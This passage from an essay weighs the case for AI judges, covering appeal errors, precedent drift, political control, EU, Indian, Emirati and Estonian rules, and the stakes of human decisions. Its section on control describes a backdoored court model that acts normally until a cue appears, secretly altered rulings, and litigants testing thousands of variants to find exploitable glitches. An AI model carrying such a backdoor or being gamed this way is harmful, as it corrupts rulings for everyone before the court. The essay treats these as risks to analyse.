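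Volokh worries that litigants would test thousands of versions of the same case to find one that exploits a glitch. Suppose one rewording in 1,000 triggers a mistake in the litigant's favour. Someone who submits a single untested version has a 0.1% chance of benefiting, while someone who first tests 3,000 versions has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Rich litigants already pay to test their arguments on mock juries, but a mock jury can't hear thousands of versions.

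Testing claims on the model would also do some good. A tenant could learn for free that her claim was hopeless, or show her landlord that he was going to lose. But a company that lets thousands of flats would have more reason to study the model, and could adjust its contracts and inspection reports until the model reliably rejected claims about "ordinary wear". This possibility weakens the evidence for the first premise of the argument from equal performance, because researchers measure accuracy on cases that people prepared for human judges. The error rate could rise once people prepare cases for the machine.

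### When the appeal court makes the same mistake

Appeals work partly because a second court tends to make different mistakes from the first. Suppose 1,000 cases each raise a question that is easy to get wrong, and the trial court gets 100 of them wrong. If every losing party appeals and the appeal court independently misses 10% of the errors, 10 wrong rulings survive, or 1% of the cases. If both courts use the same model, the appeal court may well repeat the trial court's mistakes, and nearly all 100 could survive. If the appeal court repeats half of the errors and misses 10% of the rest, about 55 survive.

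The worst case assumes that the appeal adds nothing new. But the losing party may point out the mistake, and the model may then correct itself. Human judges also make the same mistakes as one another, as the choice-of-law experiment showed.

Volokh suggests that appeals might become unnecessary, since they would go from one program to much the same program, or that courts might use a differently designed program to hear them. For questions of fact, he proposes a panel of separately designed programs that must agree unanimously or by a large majority. If three models are each wrong in 10% of two-outcome cases and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in only 0.1% of cases, and they will disagree in 27%. Real models would probably be wrong together more often, because they would have learned from many of the same judgments. A court could send the cases where the models disagree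 to people, but it would then no longer run entirely on machines.

### Where new law would come from

D'Amato expected precedent to stop developing if computers took over. *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026) gives one reason. Lawyers extend old cases to new facts, and sometimes break from a precedent while applying it. Markou argues that machine learning can imitate how courts use past decisions to correct errors, but not this creative step. He also cites Binns, who notes that a court can overrule an old precedent with a single decision, while one new example may barely change a model trained on thousands.

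Binns's point applies more to D'Amato's regression than to an LLM, which can read the latest precedent along with the case. It is less clear whether an LLM would abandon a precedent when it should. GPT-4o failed to decide like a realist in the war-crimes experiment, which is a bad sign, although GPT-4o is an old model.

The law could also develop from the model's own output. Suppose human judges have ruled 1,000 times on whether sun damage counts as ordinary wear, 600 times for tenants and 400 times for landlords. A model that always gives the more common answer would decide the next 1,000 cases for tenants, making the record 1,600 to 400. Its successor would then be trained on a record showing 80% agreement instead of 60%, although nobody had offered a new argument. Human courts also turn narrow majorities into settled rules, but a higher court usually does so openly and gives reasons, sometimes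 with a dissent that later lawyers can revive.

Volokh would deliberately let machines make law. He notes that most appeals involve technical questions, and that about half of the US Supreme Court's decisions were unanimous. For the remaining cases, companies could build competing programs with different judicial philosophies, and elected leaders or a panel of experts could choose among them. They would choose again every three years, so the law could follow changing values. The panel's members could serve staggered 18-year terms to protect the law from passing moods. An all-human "Highest Constitutional Council" could review the most divisive questions, such as abortion.

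This is a good answer to the worry that the law would freeze, but it would give politicians much more control over judges. Before choosing a program, they could ask how it would decide any case they expected to arise. Human nominees usually refuse to answer such questions. Volokh says a legislature could forbid asking them, but the ban would be hard to enforce against anyone with a copy of the program. A program that politicians had tested on thousands of cases would rarely disappoint them the way human judges sometimes do.

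### Who controls the model

Hacking is one of the practical objections Volokh takes most seriously. An outsider might change the code, a designer might sell a backdoor, or a company might alter the program to win its own lawsuits. The altered program could behave normally until a particular cue appeared in a case. Criminals can bribe or threaten human judges too, but corrupting a shared program could affect every case rather than just those in one courtroom.

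Volokh suggests auditing the code, publishing it and keeping other designs in reserve, though he concedes that people can't easily read what a trained model has learned. He also expects armed forces to face the same problem and find solutions that courts can use. Those solutions may not be enough, because an army can keep strangers away from its systems, while a court has to read whatever any litigant sends it.

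The Nation (2026) objects that companies could secretly adjust their proprietary models whenever they disliked the rulings, and that nobody could examine the models' reasoning on appeal.

Governments may have even more reason to interfere, since courts can strike down their laws and free people they have unlawfully detained. A government that dislikes the rulings of 1,000 judges has to replace or pressure them one by one, which takes time and attracts attention. If one model decided every case, a single update could change how it rules in all of them at once, and officials could describe the update as routine maintenance.

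Winter, in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, explains how power could move to the legislature even if nobody tampered with the model. He thinks AI could make courts more equal and policy choices clearer, but he expects AI courts to have less democratic legitimacy than human ones. Legislatures would use this to justify more detailed laws that left the courts little discretion. Voters would then blame the legislature for unpopular rulings, so even politicians who valued independent courts might restrict the AI further. AI courts may not lack legitimacy, however, since people might come to trust them more than they trust politicians. That trust would make the courts harder to weaken openly, but it would also make secret control of them more valuable.

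Another scholar, Michaels, fears that the community of lawyers and law professors would shrink without human judges, and that few people would then notice abuses of power. Winter replies that public attention could shift from individual cases to the laws themselves, where it might do more good. This is plausible for general rules but less so for unlawful arrests, which often come to light because a lawyer takes the case.

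Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, rejects the idea that automation would achieve "a rule of law, not of men", because he thinks it only shifts responsibility from judges, regulators and lawyers to the people who write the code. He therefore wants particular people to explain automated judgments and answer for them, and he prefers software that assists lawyers to software that replaces them. Pasquale writes mainly about civil legal practice, such as tax software and contracts, but his point is stronger for a whole court system. A losing party can find out who her judge was and who appointed him, but she is unlikely to know who set a threshold in the court's software, even though that choice affects everyone.

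### The legal singularity

Aidid and Alarie, two law professors in Toronto, make an ambitious case for automating the law. In *How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Law Radically Better*, they define the "legal singularity" as a future state in which technology keeps the law functionally complete. Their 2023 book, *The Legal Singularity*, explains this as a state in which practically any legal question would have an instant and just answer. *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?*, Alschner's (2023) review of the book, describes their examples. A speed limit could vary with the traffic and the driver's experience, and a mix of automated systems and systems that draw on human judgment could make millions of decisions in place of today's judiciary.

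Aidid and Alarie begin by pointing out that most people can't afford a lawyer or understand the law without one, so legal uncertainty helps whoever can pay to exploit it. A landlord can keep a $1,500 deposit for months because the tenant doesn't know whether she would win in court. If both could look up the answer, he would have little reason to hold out. In response to critics who defend human legal reasoning, Aidid and Alarie cite evidence that it produces predictable injustices, particularly for women and people of colour. They also report that their models predict with over 90% accuracy how courts will apply one American tax doctrine.

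Alschner points out that even a model this accurate gives a probability, not the certainty that the legal singularity is supposed to bring. The model also depends on having judges whose rulings it can predict. If it replaced them, it could predict its own rulings perfectly, and its accuracy would no longer be evidence that it was applying the law correctly.

Markou accepts that courts are slow, expensive and unequal, but argues that the legal singularity would replace law with continuous technical control. He takes the term "autopoiesis" from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and uses it for the way law reproduces itself through decisions that build on earlier ones and can be revised by later ones. In Markou's "engineered" version, technical control replaces this process, although the words "rule" and "reason" remain in use. People still exercise discretion, but they do so when they choose training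 data, set thresholds and handle exceptions.

He also defends what he calls structured friction, meaning the time, reasons and opportunities to object that legal procedure provides. Part of its purpose is to keep rules in force when people break them. If most landlords wrongly kept deposits, a court would still apply the rule against doing so, but a system that constantly adapted to people's behaviour might come to treat the practice as normal.

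Markou concludes that the result would no longer be law, which is partly a dispute about what "law" means. His point about hidden discretion is more useful, but it can also support automation. He thinks ordinary people have even less access to software contracts and technical committees than to courts. Yet a tenants' group could challenge a published threshold once on behalf of everyone, which is easier than persuading several hundred judges. Friction also does harm, as when workers abandon good claims because the process takes too long. A designer could keep the useful friction by making every change to the rules slow and public, while having the system answer simple questions at once.

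Alarie's stated aim is more modest. In the University of Toronto's *The Legal Singularity*, he says the technology would give judges more information for exercising their discretion and is not meant to replace legal professionals. His new book with Samuel Becher, *Superjustice*, also proposes to combine human wisdom with AI, according to TaxProf Blog's *Becher & Alarie* (2026). Such a system would avoid many of the dangers of a fully automated one, as long as the people in it made real decisions.

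### The dignity of judicial office

A court has no army, so its power over a government depends on respect for its rulings. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Tamez and Symons argue that automation threatens this respect. They distinguish the intrinsic dignity of every person, which no technology can reduce, from social dignity, which comes with a role and can rise or fall. A judge's social dignity depends on independence, good conduct and courtroom ritual, and on weighing arguments and giving reasons. Tamez and Symons fear that judges who hand over too much of that work will lose the skill and become overseers of a machine's output.

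They also doubt that AI can replace a trusted colleague. A judge feels pressure to think again when a respected colleague disagrees, but can easily ignore a program. They accept AI as an aid but not as a replacement.

Tamez and Symons consider the objection that fairer results and fewer people in prison would be worth some loss of judicial status. They reply mainly that current tools don't offer large enough benefits, because the data are unreliable and the tools can tie judges to one philosophy of punishment. This reply depends on how well the tools perform. They add that human involvement protects the dignity of the people before the court, who need to be able to question a decision and object to it.

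Status alone is a poor reason to keep anyone in a job, and Tamez and Symons concede that it might be good for some roles to lose dignity. Judges' status matters to the public because of what it achieves. A president who ignores a judge's order openly defies a recognised authority, but could excuse ignoring a program's order by saying that the software malfunctioned. More accurate rulings would not by themselves remove that excuse, although long public experience of reliable AI courts might.

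### Competing models, public ownership and open testing

Three safeguards could reduce some of these dangers, but each has limits.

| Danger | Several competing models | Public ownership | Open testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and appeal share errors | Helps if the models err differently | No effect | Finds some errors |
| Litigants exploit glitches | Helps if the models vote | No effect | Makes it easier |
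| A company steers rulings | Helps | Removes the company's control | Can reveal it |
| The government steers rulings | Helps if the government doesn't choose the models | Makes it easier | Can reveal it |
| The law stops developing | Helps if the models disagree | No effect | Little effect |
| Fewer people know the law | No effect | No effect | Little effect |

Competing models help most if they decide each case together. Models can disagree as widely as judges do, so if each case went to only one model, the result would depend on which one happened to get it.

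Public ownership would stop a company from changing rulings for profit, but the state is a party to every criminal case and would then own the judge as well. An independent body could control the model instead, with members who serve long, staggered terms, as on Volokh's panel.

Open testing reveals secret changes only if the public can test the version that the court uses. The court could publish a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered it. It could also delay each update until outsiders had compared the old and new versions on the same cases. Open testing would still help people hunt for glitches to exploit, because a company looking for a loophole needs the same access as an advocacy group looking for racial bias.

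None of these safeguards would preserve a profession of people who know how to judge. Volokh admits that relying on AI judges might leave far fewer people who know the law, and his contest needs expert readers to evaluate the programs. He thinks scholars and activists could take over this role from retired judges. They could criticise the machine's rulings, but if the system failed, none of them would have run a court before.

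## Laws that reserve judging for people, and the argument from high stakes

By late 2026, several governments and courts had drawn a line between the judicial work AI may do and the work a person must do. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), an advisory committee for New York's state courts concluded that a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. Governments and courts elsewhere have written longer rules to specify which tasks count as judgment.

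### The European Union

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, imposes duties on others that it calls high-risk, and leaves most alone. The high-risk list, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. Courts may use such systems, but suppliers must manage their risks, document how they work and design them so that people can oversee them. The supplier first decides whether its product is high-risk, but regulators can disagree.

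The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of where the line falls.

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| High-risk | Drafting a judgment, a small-claims decision or an order to pay an undisputed debt; choosing precedents that fit the facts and suggesting how they apply |
| On the list but normally exempt | Sorting new claims by type; checking a judge's finished draft for factual questions it missed |
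| Not on the list | Transcribing hearings; assigning cases by workload; arranging the evidence into a timeline |

An AI that checks a judge's draft therefore faces lighter rules than one that writes the first draft. This makes sense if the main danger is that a judge will adopt the AI's conclusion before reaching her own.

None of these examples involves an AI deciding a case alone. *Recital 61* of the Act states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". But a recital explains the purpose of an EU law and does not create a duty by itself, and the Act's list of banned practices does not include AI judges. A country that replaced its small-claims judges with AI would plainly go against the recital, but anyone who challenged it would probably also have to rely on other law, such as the right to an independent tribunal. The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply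 yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, comes closer to a right to a human decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them, as a court judgment does, or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, if a contract with the person makes the decision necessary, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

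The third exception matters most for courts, because it lets a parliament authorise automated judgments. Article 22 makes human decisions the default and leaves elected legislators to decide when to depart from it. (A separate directive has a similar rule for criminal justice.)

A court may not be able to avoid Article 22 by having a judge sign whatever the software recommends, even though the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score could itself count as an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a recommendation that judges nearly always follow.

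### India's draft rules

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) contain much firmer bans, but despite their title they are not yet law. The court published them as a draft in June 2026, and Jagran (2026), a Hindi news outlet, still described them as a draft in late November.

Under the draft, no court could issue a judgment or order, or make a finding of fact, through an algorithm alone. AI could advise on how to decide a case or what sentence to impose, but a judge would have to evaluate the advice independently. Courts could not use AI to score anyone's risk of fleeing or reoffending, assess eligibility for bail or decide whether a witness was credible, and no authority could relax these bans.

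Otherwise the draft is favourable to AI. Courts could use it for legal research, translation, transcription and scheduling, with approval and human checks. A court that refused to allow an AI tool would have to record its reasons. A permanent body of judges, officials and experts would set national standards, and a committee of judges in each High Court would approve particular systems. Kerala's High Court already requires the state's courts to use an AI tool to record witness testimony, according to Jagran.

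Some of the details will be hard to apply. The draft allows advisory output on how to decide a case but bans tools that predict the outcome of a dispute. A model could apparently lawfully advise that a claim should succeed but not predict that it probably will, although it could produce both statements from the same papers. The draft also bans unexplainable AI wherever it may materially affect someone's rights or liberty. It treats a system as explainable if it can give a non-specialist an understandable account of how it reached its output. LLMs give such accounts easily, but the definition includes no test of whether they are true.

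The draft's ban on risk scores would apply however accurate the scores were. Even if a tool could identify people who would return to court if released, Indian judges could not use it, and some of those people would stay in jail as a result.

### Abu Dhabi's judicial platform

The law firm HSF Kramer says the United Arab Emirates launched "the world's first fully integrated AI-powered judicial platform" on 28 July 2026, but "launched" seems too strong. A state news agency report carried by Aletihad describes officials discussing a work plan for Abu Dhabi's courts, with a first phase expected in September and the rest following over 18 months.

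Besides finding precedents, the platform is meant to analyse case files, help draft judicial documents and give judges recommendations. Officials promise "full human supervision and validation", and judges are to keep their independent judgment and discretion, but a promise like this is easier to change than a law.

A steering committee led by the undersecretary of the Abu Dhabi Judicial Department is managing the project. The department's chairman, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's vice-president and a deputy prime minister. The executive is therefore involved in building a system that will recommend rulings, which is a reason for outsiders to test it.

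The same department is introducing software to predict behaviour in its prisons. Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department adopts AI-driven projects for correctional centres* reports that the aim is to carry out tasks "with minimal human intervention". A prisoner could have a human judge at his trial but very little human attention afterwards. Bans like India's might not help him much, because they cover court processes.

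### Does Estonia have AI judges?

The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated a story from *Wired* that the Ministry of Justice had asked Estonia's chief data officer to design an AI judge for small claims, whose decisions a human judge could revise. Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?*, goes further and writes that Estonia "is using AI judges" for such cases.

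The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the *Wired* article misleading and denies that there was ever such a project "or even an ambition". Estonia could have changed its policy after that February 2022 statement, but Mystal gives no evidence that it did.

The ministry's actual plan concerned the payment-order procedure, which handles about half of Estonia's civil cases. Court officials at a single courthouse process these claims for money in a few fixed steps, and the ministry thought the procedure could become automatic. Estonia could therefore take people out of a very large share of its civil cases without building anything that resembles a judge. If the software only followed rules written by people, it would probably fall outside the AI Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes such programs. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply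 to decisions about individual debtors, because it covers automated processing of any kind.

Mystal also reports a Chinese government claim that AI decides millions of cases a year in China. Chinese courts do use AI widely, including to propose sentencing ranges. But in 2022 China's Supreme People's Court stated in a published opinion that AI may not replace judges in making decisions and that AI output is only for reference.

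### Is there a right to a human decision?

Most of these rules assume that people have a right to a human decision-maker. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, questioned this assumption in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considered four possible justifications for such a right in state decisions generally, including those about bail and welfare.

1. Human decisions are more accurate across the population.
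2. People have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and in receiving reasons.
3. Machine decisions are not sufficiently reasoned, or not sufficiently about the individual.
4. Machine decisions harm people other than those they concern.

Huq concluded that none of them supports a general right. The first fails wherever the machine is more accurate. The second and third also count against many human decisions, such as a bail order that a busy judge makes from paper files. The fourth might justify limits on particular systems, but harm to third parties does not give the person before the court a right to a human judge.

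Huq instead proposed a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a forecast is well calibrated if the events it rates at 30% happen 30% of the time. Huq's right also covers concerns about fair procedure, privacy and discrimination. The technical limits of predictive tools would determine what a machine may decide, rather than a principle that certain decisions belong to people.

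A right to a human decision can also harm the other side of a dispute. Someone who insists on a human travel agent might get worse service, but only for herself. If human judges make more mistakes than the machine, a tenant who insists on a human judge exposes her landlord to those mistakes too.

One reply is that calibration only measures how well a program's probabilities match outcomes across a group of cases, while a court has to decide each person's case. Suppose 60 of every 100 tenants who sue deserve their deposits back. A program that gives every tenant a 60% chance of being in the right is perfectly calibrated, even though it ignores the facts of every case. Huq could require accuracy as well, but even an accurate system might not give the tenant an answer about her own carpet.

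In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira makes the related argument that a court can bind people only if a human judge has written, and can defend, a justification specific to their case. On this view, human reasons are part of judicial power itself, and accuracy cannot replace them. The argument is convincing about the need for reasons specific to the case, but it needs a further premise to show that a human must write them. De Oliveira's premise is that AI systems produce only correlations, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument depends on the same premise.

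A second reply is that Huq's right is harder to enforce when the court is a machine. Someone who believes that a welfare agency's software is badly made can take the agency to court, but someone who believes the same of a machine judge has to complain to another machine or to a person. The right therefore works best when human judges remain to hear such complaints, and it gives less support to replacing all of them. It would also be hard for one litigant to use, since she would have to compare thousands of rulings to show that a system is badly calibrated, whereas she can ask for a human judge without proving anything. A public auditor with access to all the rulings could make that comparison.

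### Where judges would draw the line

Many judges already use AI, though using it is different from accepting a machine's decision. *From Process to Evidence* reports that in a survey of 112 American federal judges, more than 60% used at least one AI tool and 30% used AI for legal research.

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argued in *The Daily Telegraph* in June 2026 that AI should never replace human judges. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he thinks AI is very useful for handling masses of documents, as in complex fraud cases. But he argues that a judge must be able to empathise with people, and that "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important". He adds that people will not accept losing to a machine as readily as losing to a person.

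Sumption's prediction about acceptance could turn out to be wrong as people get used to AI. His point about emotion is harder to assess. A judge moved by a mother's account of her efforts to give up drugs may notice that she has really changed. But emotion can also mislead judges, as the remorse of the fictional general Horvat may have done in the war-crimes experiment. Sumption needs to show either that judges' feelings improve their decisions more often than they distort them, or that litigants are owed a judge with feelings regardless.

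Erin Solovey, Brian Flanagan and Daniel Chen asked 12 British judges about AI for a study presented in 2025. Five of them sat on the UK Supreme Court, so the group is not representative. Smith reports in *No judicial drones* that the judges saw a role for AI in recommending sentences and settlement amounts, and even in fully resolving some small claims. One contrasted a "cheap and cheerful" tool for a £500 dispute over a used car with a decision to send someone to prison or take away their children. In cases about liberty, custody or guilt, the judges wanted a human to decide "as a matter of principle".

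Smith sums up their position as: even if the machine were right, it would be wrong. The wording is his, but an objection of principle does seem to imply it. One judge spoke of the "catharsis" of a trial, which lets the loser say that he understands why he lost. Another said that a judge sometimes sees that logic is leading to the wrong conclusion, and that the case needs "a practical, humane result".

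The phrase "cheap and cheerful" suggests where some of this intuition comes from. It clearly makes sense to keep a cheap but less accurate machine for small disputes. But the argument from equal performance is about a machine that is no worse than the judges. If the machine is better, high stakes seem at first to be a reason to use it.

### The argument from high stakes

The judges' view can be set out as an argument.

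1. The more a person could lose, the more care a court owes her.
2. A person who could lose her liberty or her children is owed the greatest care.
3. The greatest care includes a decision by a human judge.
4. So a human judge must decide such cases.

If "care" means avoiding mistakes, the third premise is false if the machine makes fewer of them. If it means treating the person properly, by hearing her, giving her reasons and having someone answer for the result, the premise may be true, but the court has to weigh proper treatment against the extra mistakes.

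Suppose that judges reach the wrong outcome in 6 of 100 serious cases and an AI in 4. Refusing the AI means two more wrong outcomes in every 100 cases, while all 100 people get a human judge. Let H be the harm of a wrong outcome and V the value to each person of having a human judge. Keeping the judges is better if

100 × V > 2 × H, or V > H ÷ 50.

Doubling the stakes doubles H, the harm of a mistake. If it also doubles V, the value of having a human judge, the comparison doesn't change. So high stakes favour human judges only if V grows faster than H. People who appeal to high stakes rarely argue that it does, and it isn't obvious. The fairness experiments found no good evidence that people object more strongly to a machine judge when prison is at stake than when a refund is.

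The US Supreme Court made a similar calculation in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). It held that the procedure the Constitution requires depends on what people stand to lose, how far extra safeguards would reduce the risk of a mistake, and the burden on the government. A human judge who made more mistakes than the machine would do badly on this test. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised the test soon after the decision for giving too little weight to dignity and equality. If he is right, a less accurate human judge could still be worth having, but the test's critics would have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

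### Prison, discrimination and money

The table applies the formula to three invented cases with the same error rates. The last column shows how much a human judge would have to be worth to each person to justify the extra mistakes.

| Case | Harm of a wrong outcome | Required value of a human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | Five years in prison | About 37 days in prison |
| Discrimination claim | $60,000 in lost pay | $1,200 |
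| Tenant's deposit | $1,500 | $30 |

An innocent defendant would probably not spend 37 days in prison to have a human decide his case. But a defendant's claims to a hearing, to reasons and to someone who answers for the verdict are also strongest when he faces prison, because the court condemns him as well as taking away his freedom. A defendant who accepts that he did wrong might value a judge who understood why he did it, and the public may want a person to take responsibility for locking someone up.

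The total number of mistakes also doesn't distinguish wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals. Suppose the judges' six errors are one wrongful conviction and five wrongful acquittals, while the AI's four are three wrongful convictions and one wrongful acquittal. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction counts ten times as much as a wrongful acquittal, the judges' errors add up to 15 (10 + 5) and the AI's to 31 (30 + 1), so the AI does about twice as much harm despite making fewer mistakes. This objection depends on the AI's performance, and it would no longer apply if the AI also convicted fewer innocent people.

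If the AI is better on both counts, a court that insists on human judges should at least use it to check convictions. The court could require a second judge to review any case in which the first would convict and the AI would acquit. The defendant would still have a human judge, and the reviews would catch some wrongful convictions. India's proposed ban on predicting outcomes might prevent this check, which would be a serious drawback of the ban.

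**Discrimination.** An employee who proves that her employer paid her less because of her race wins her lost pay. The ruling also affirms that she was entitled to equal treatment, and it may protect her colleagues. The harm from a mistake or a poor hearing therefore goes beyond the $60,000.

Who suffers from the mistakes matters especially in these cases. Suppose that 80 of 100 claimants belong to a majority group and 20 to a minority. Human judges make five mistakes in the majority's cases (6.25%) and one in the minority's (5%). The AI makes one mistake in the majority's cases (1.25%) and three in the minority's (15%). It makes fewer mistakes overall, four instead of six, but triples the minority's error rate. A court that enforces equality could hardly defend using it, so the AI would have to do at least as well as the judges for each group, as well as overall.

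Even then, claimants may disagree about which judge treats them with more respect. Mystal, who is Black, writes that he would never trust an AI to assess his credibility from his face, but he harshly criticizes how human judges treat Black Americans. Some claimants would rather face a machine that had passed tests for bias than a judge who had never been tested.

Many tenants might pay $30 to have a person listen to them, so the formula alone doesn't explain why small claims should go to machines first. It leaves out the cost of the judge. If a human hearing costs the public $200 more than an AI hearing, a human judge must be worth $230 to each tenant, or about 15% of the amount in dispute. The same $200 raises the figure for the discrimination claim only from $1,200 to $1,400, or about 2% of the amount at stake.

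Mistakes about money are also easier to repair. If the state saved $200 on each of 100 deposit cases, it would have $20,000, more than enough to refund the $6,000 that the AI's four wrong decisions would cost, if anyone could identify them. The state could not give back five years in prison, however much it saved. Because that loss is permanent, wrongful imprisonment is worse whoever causes it, which is a reason to choose the more accurate decision-maker as well as to want someone to answer for the decision.
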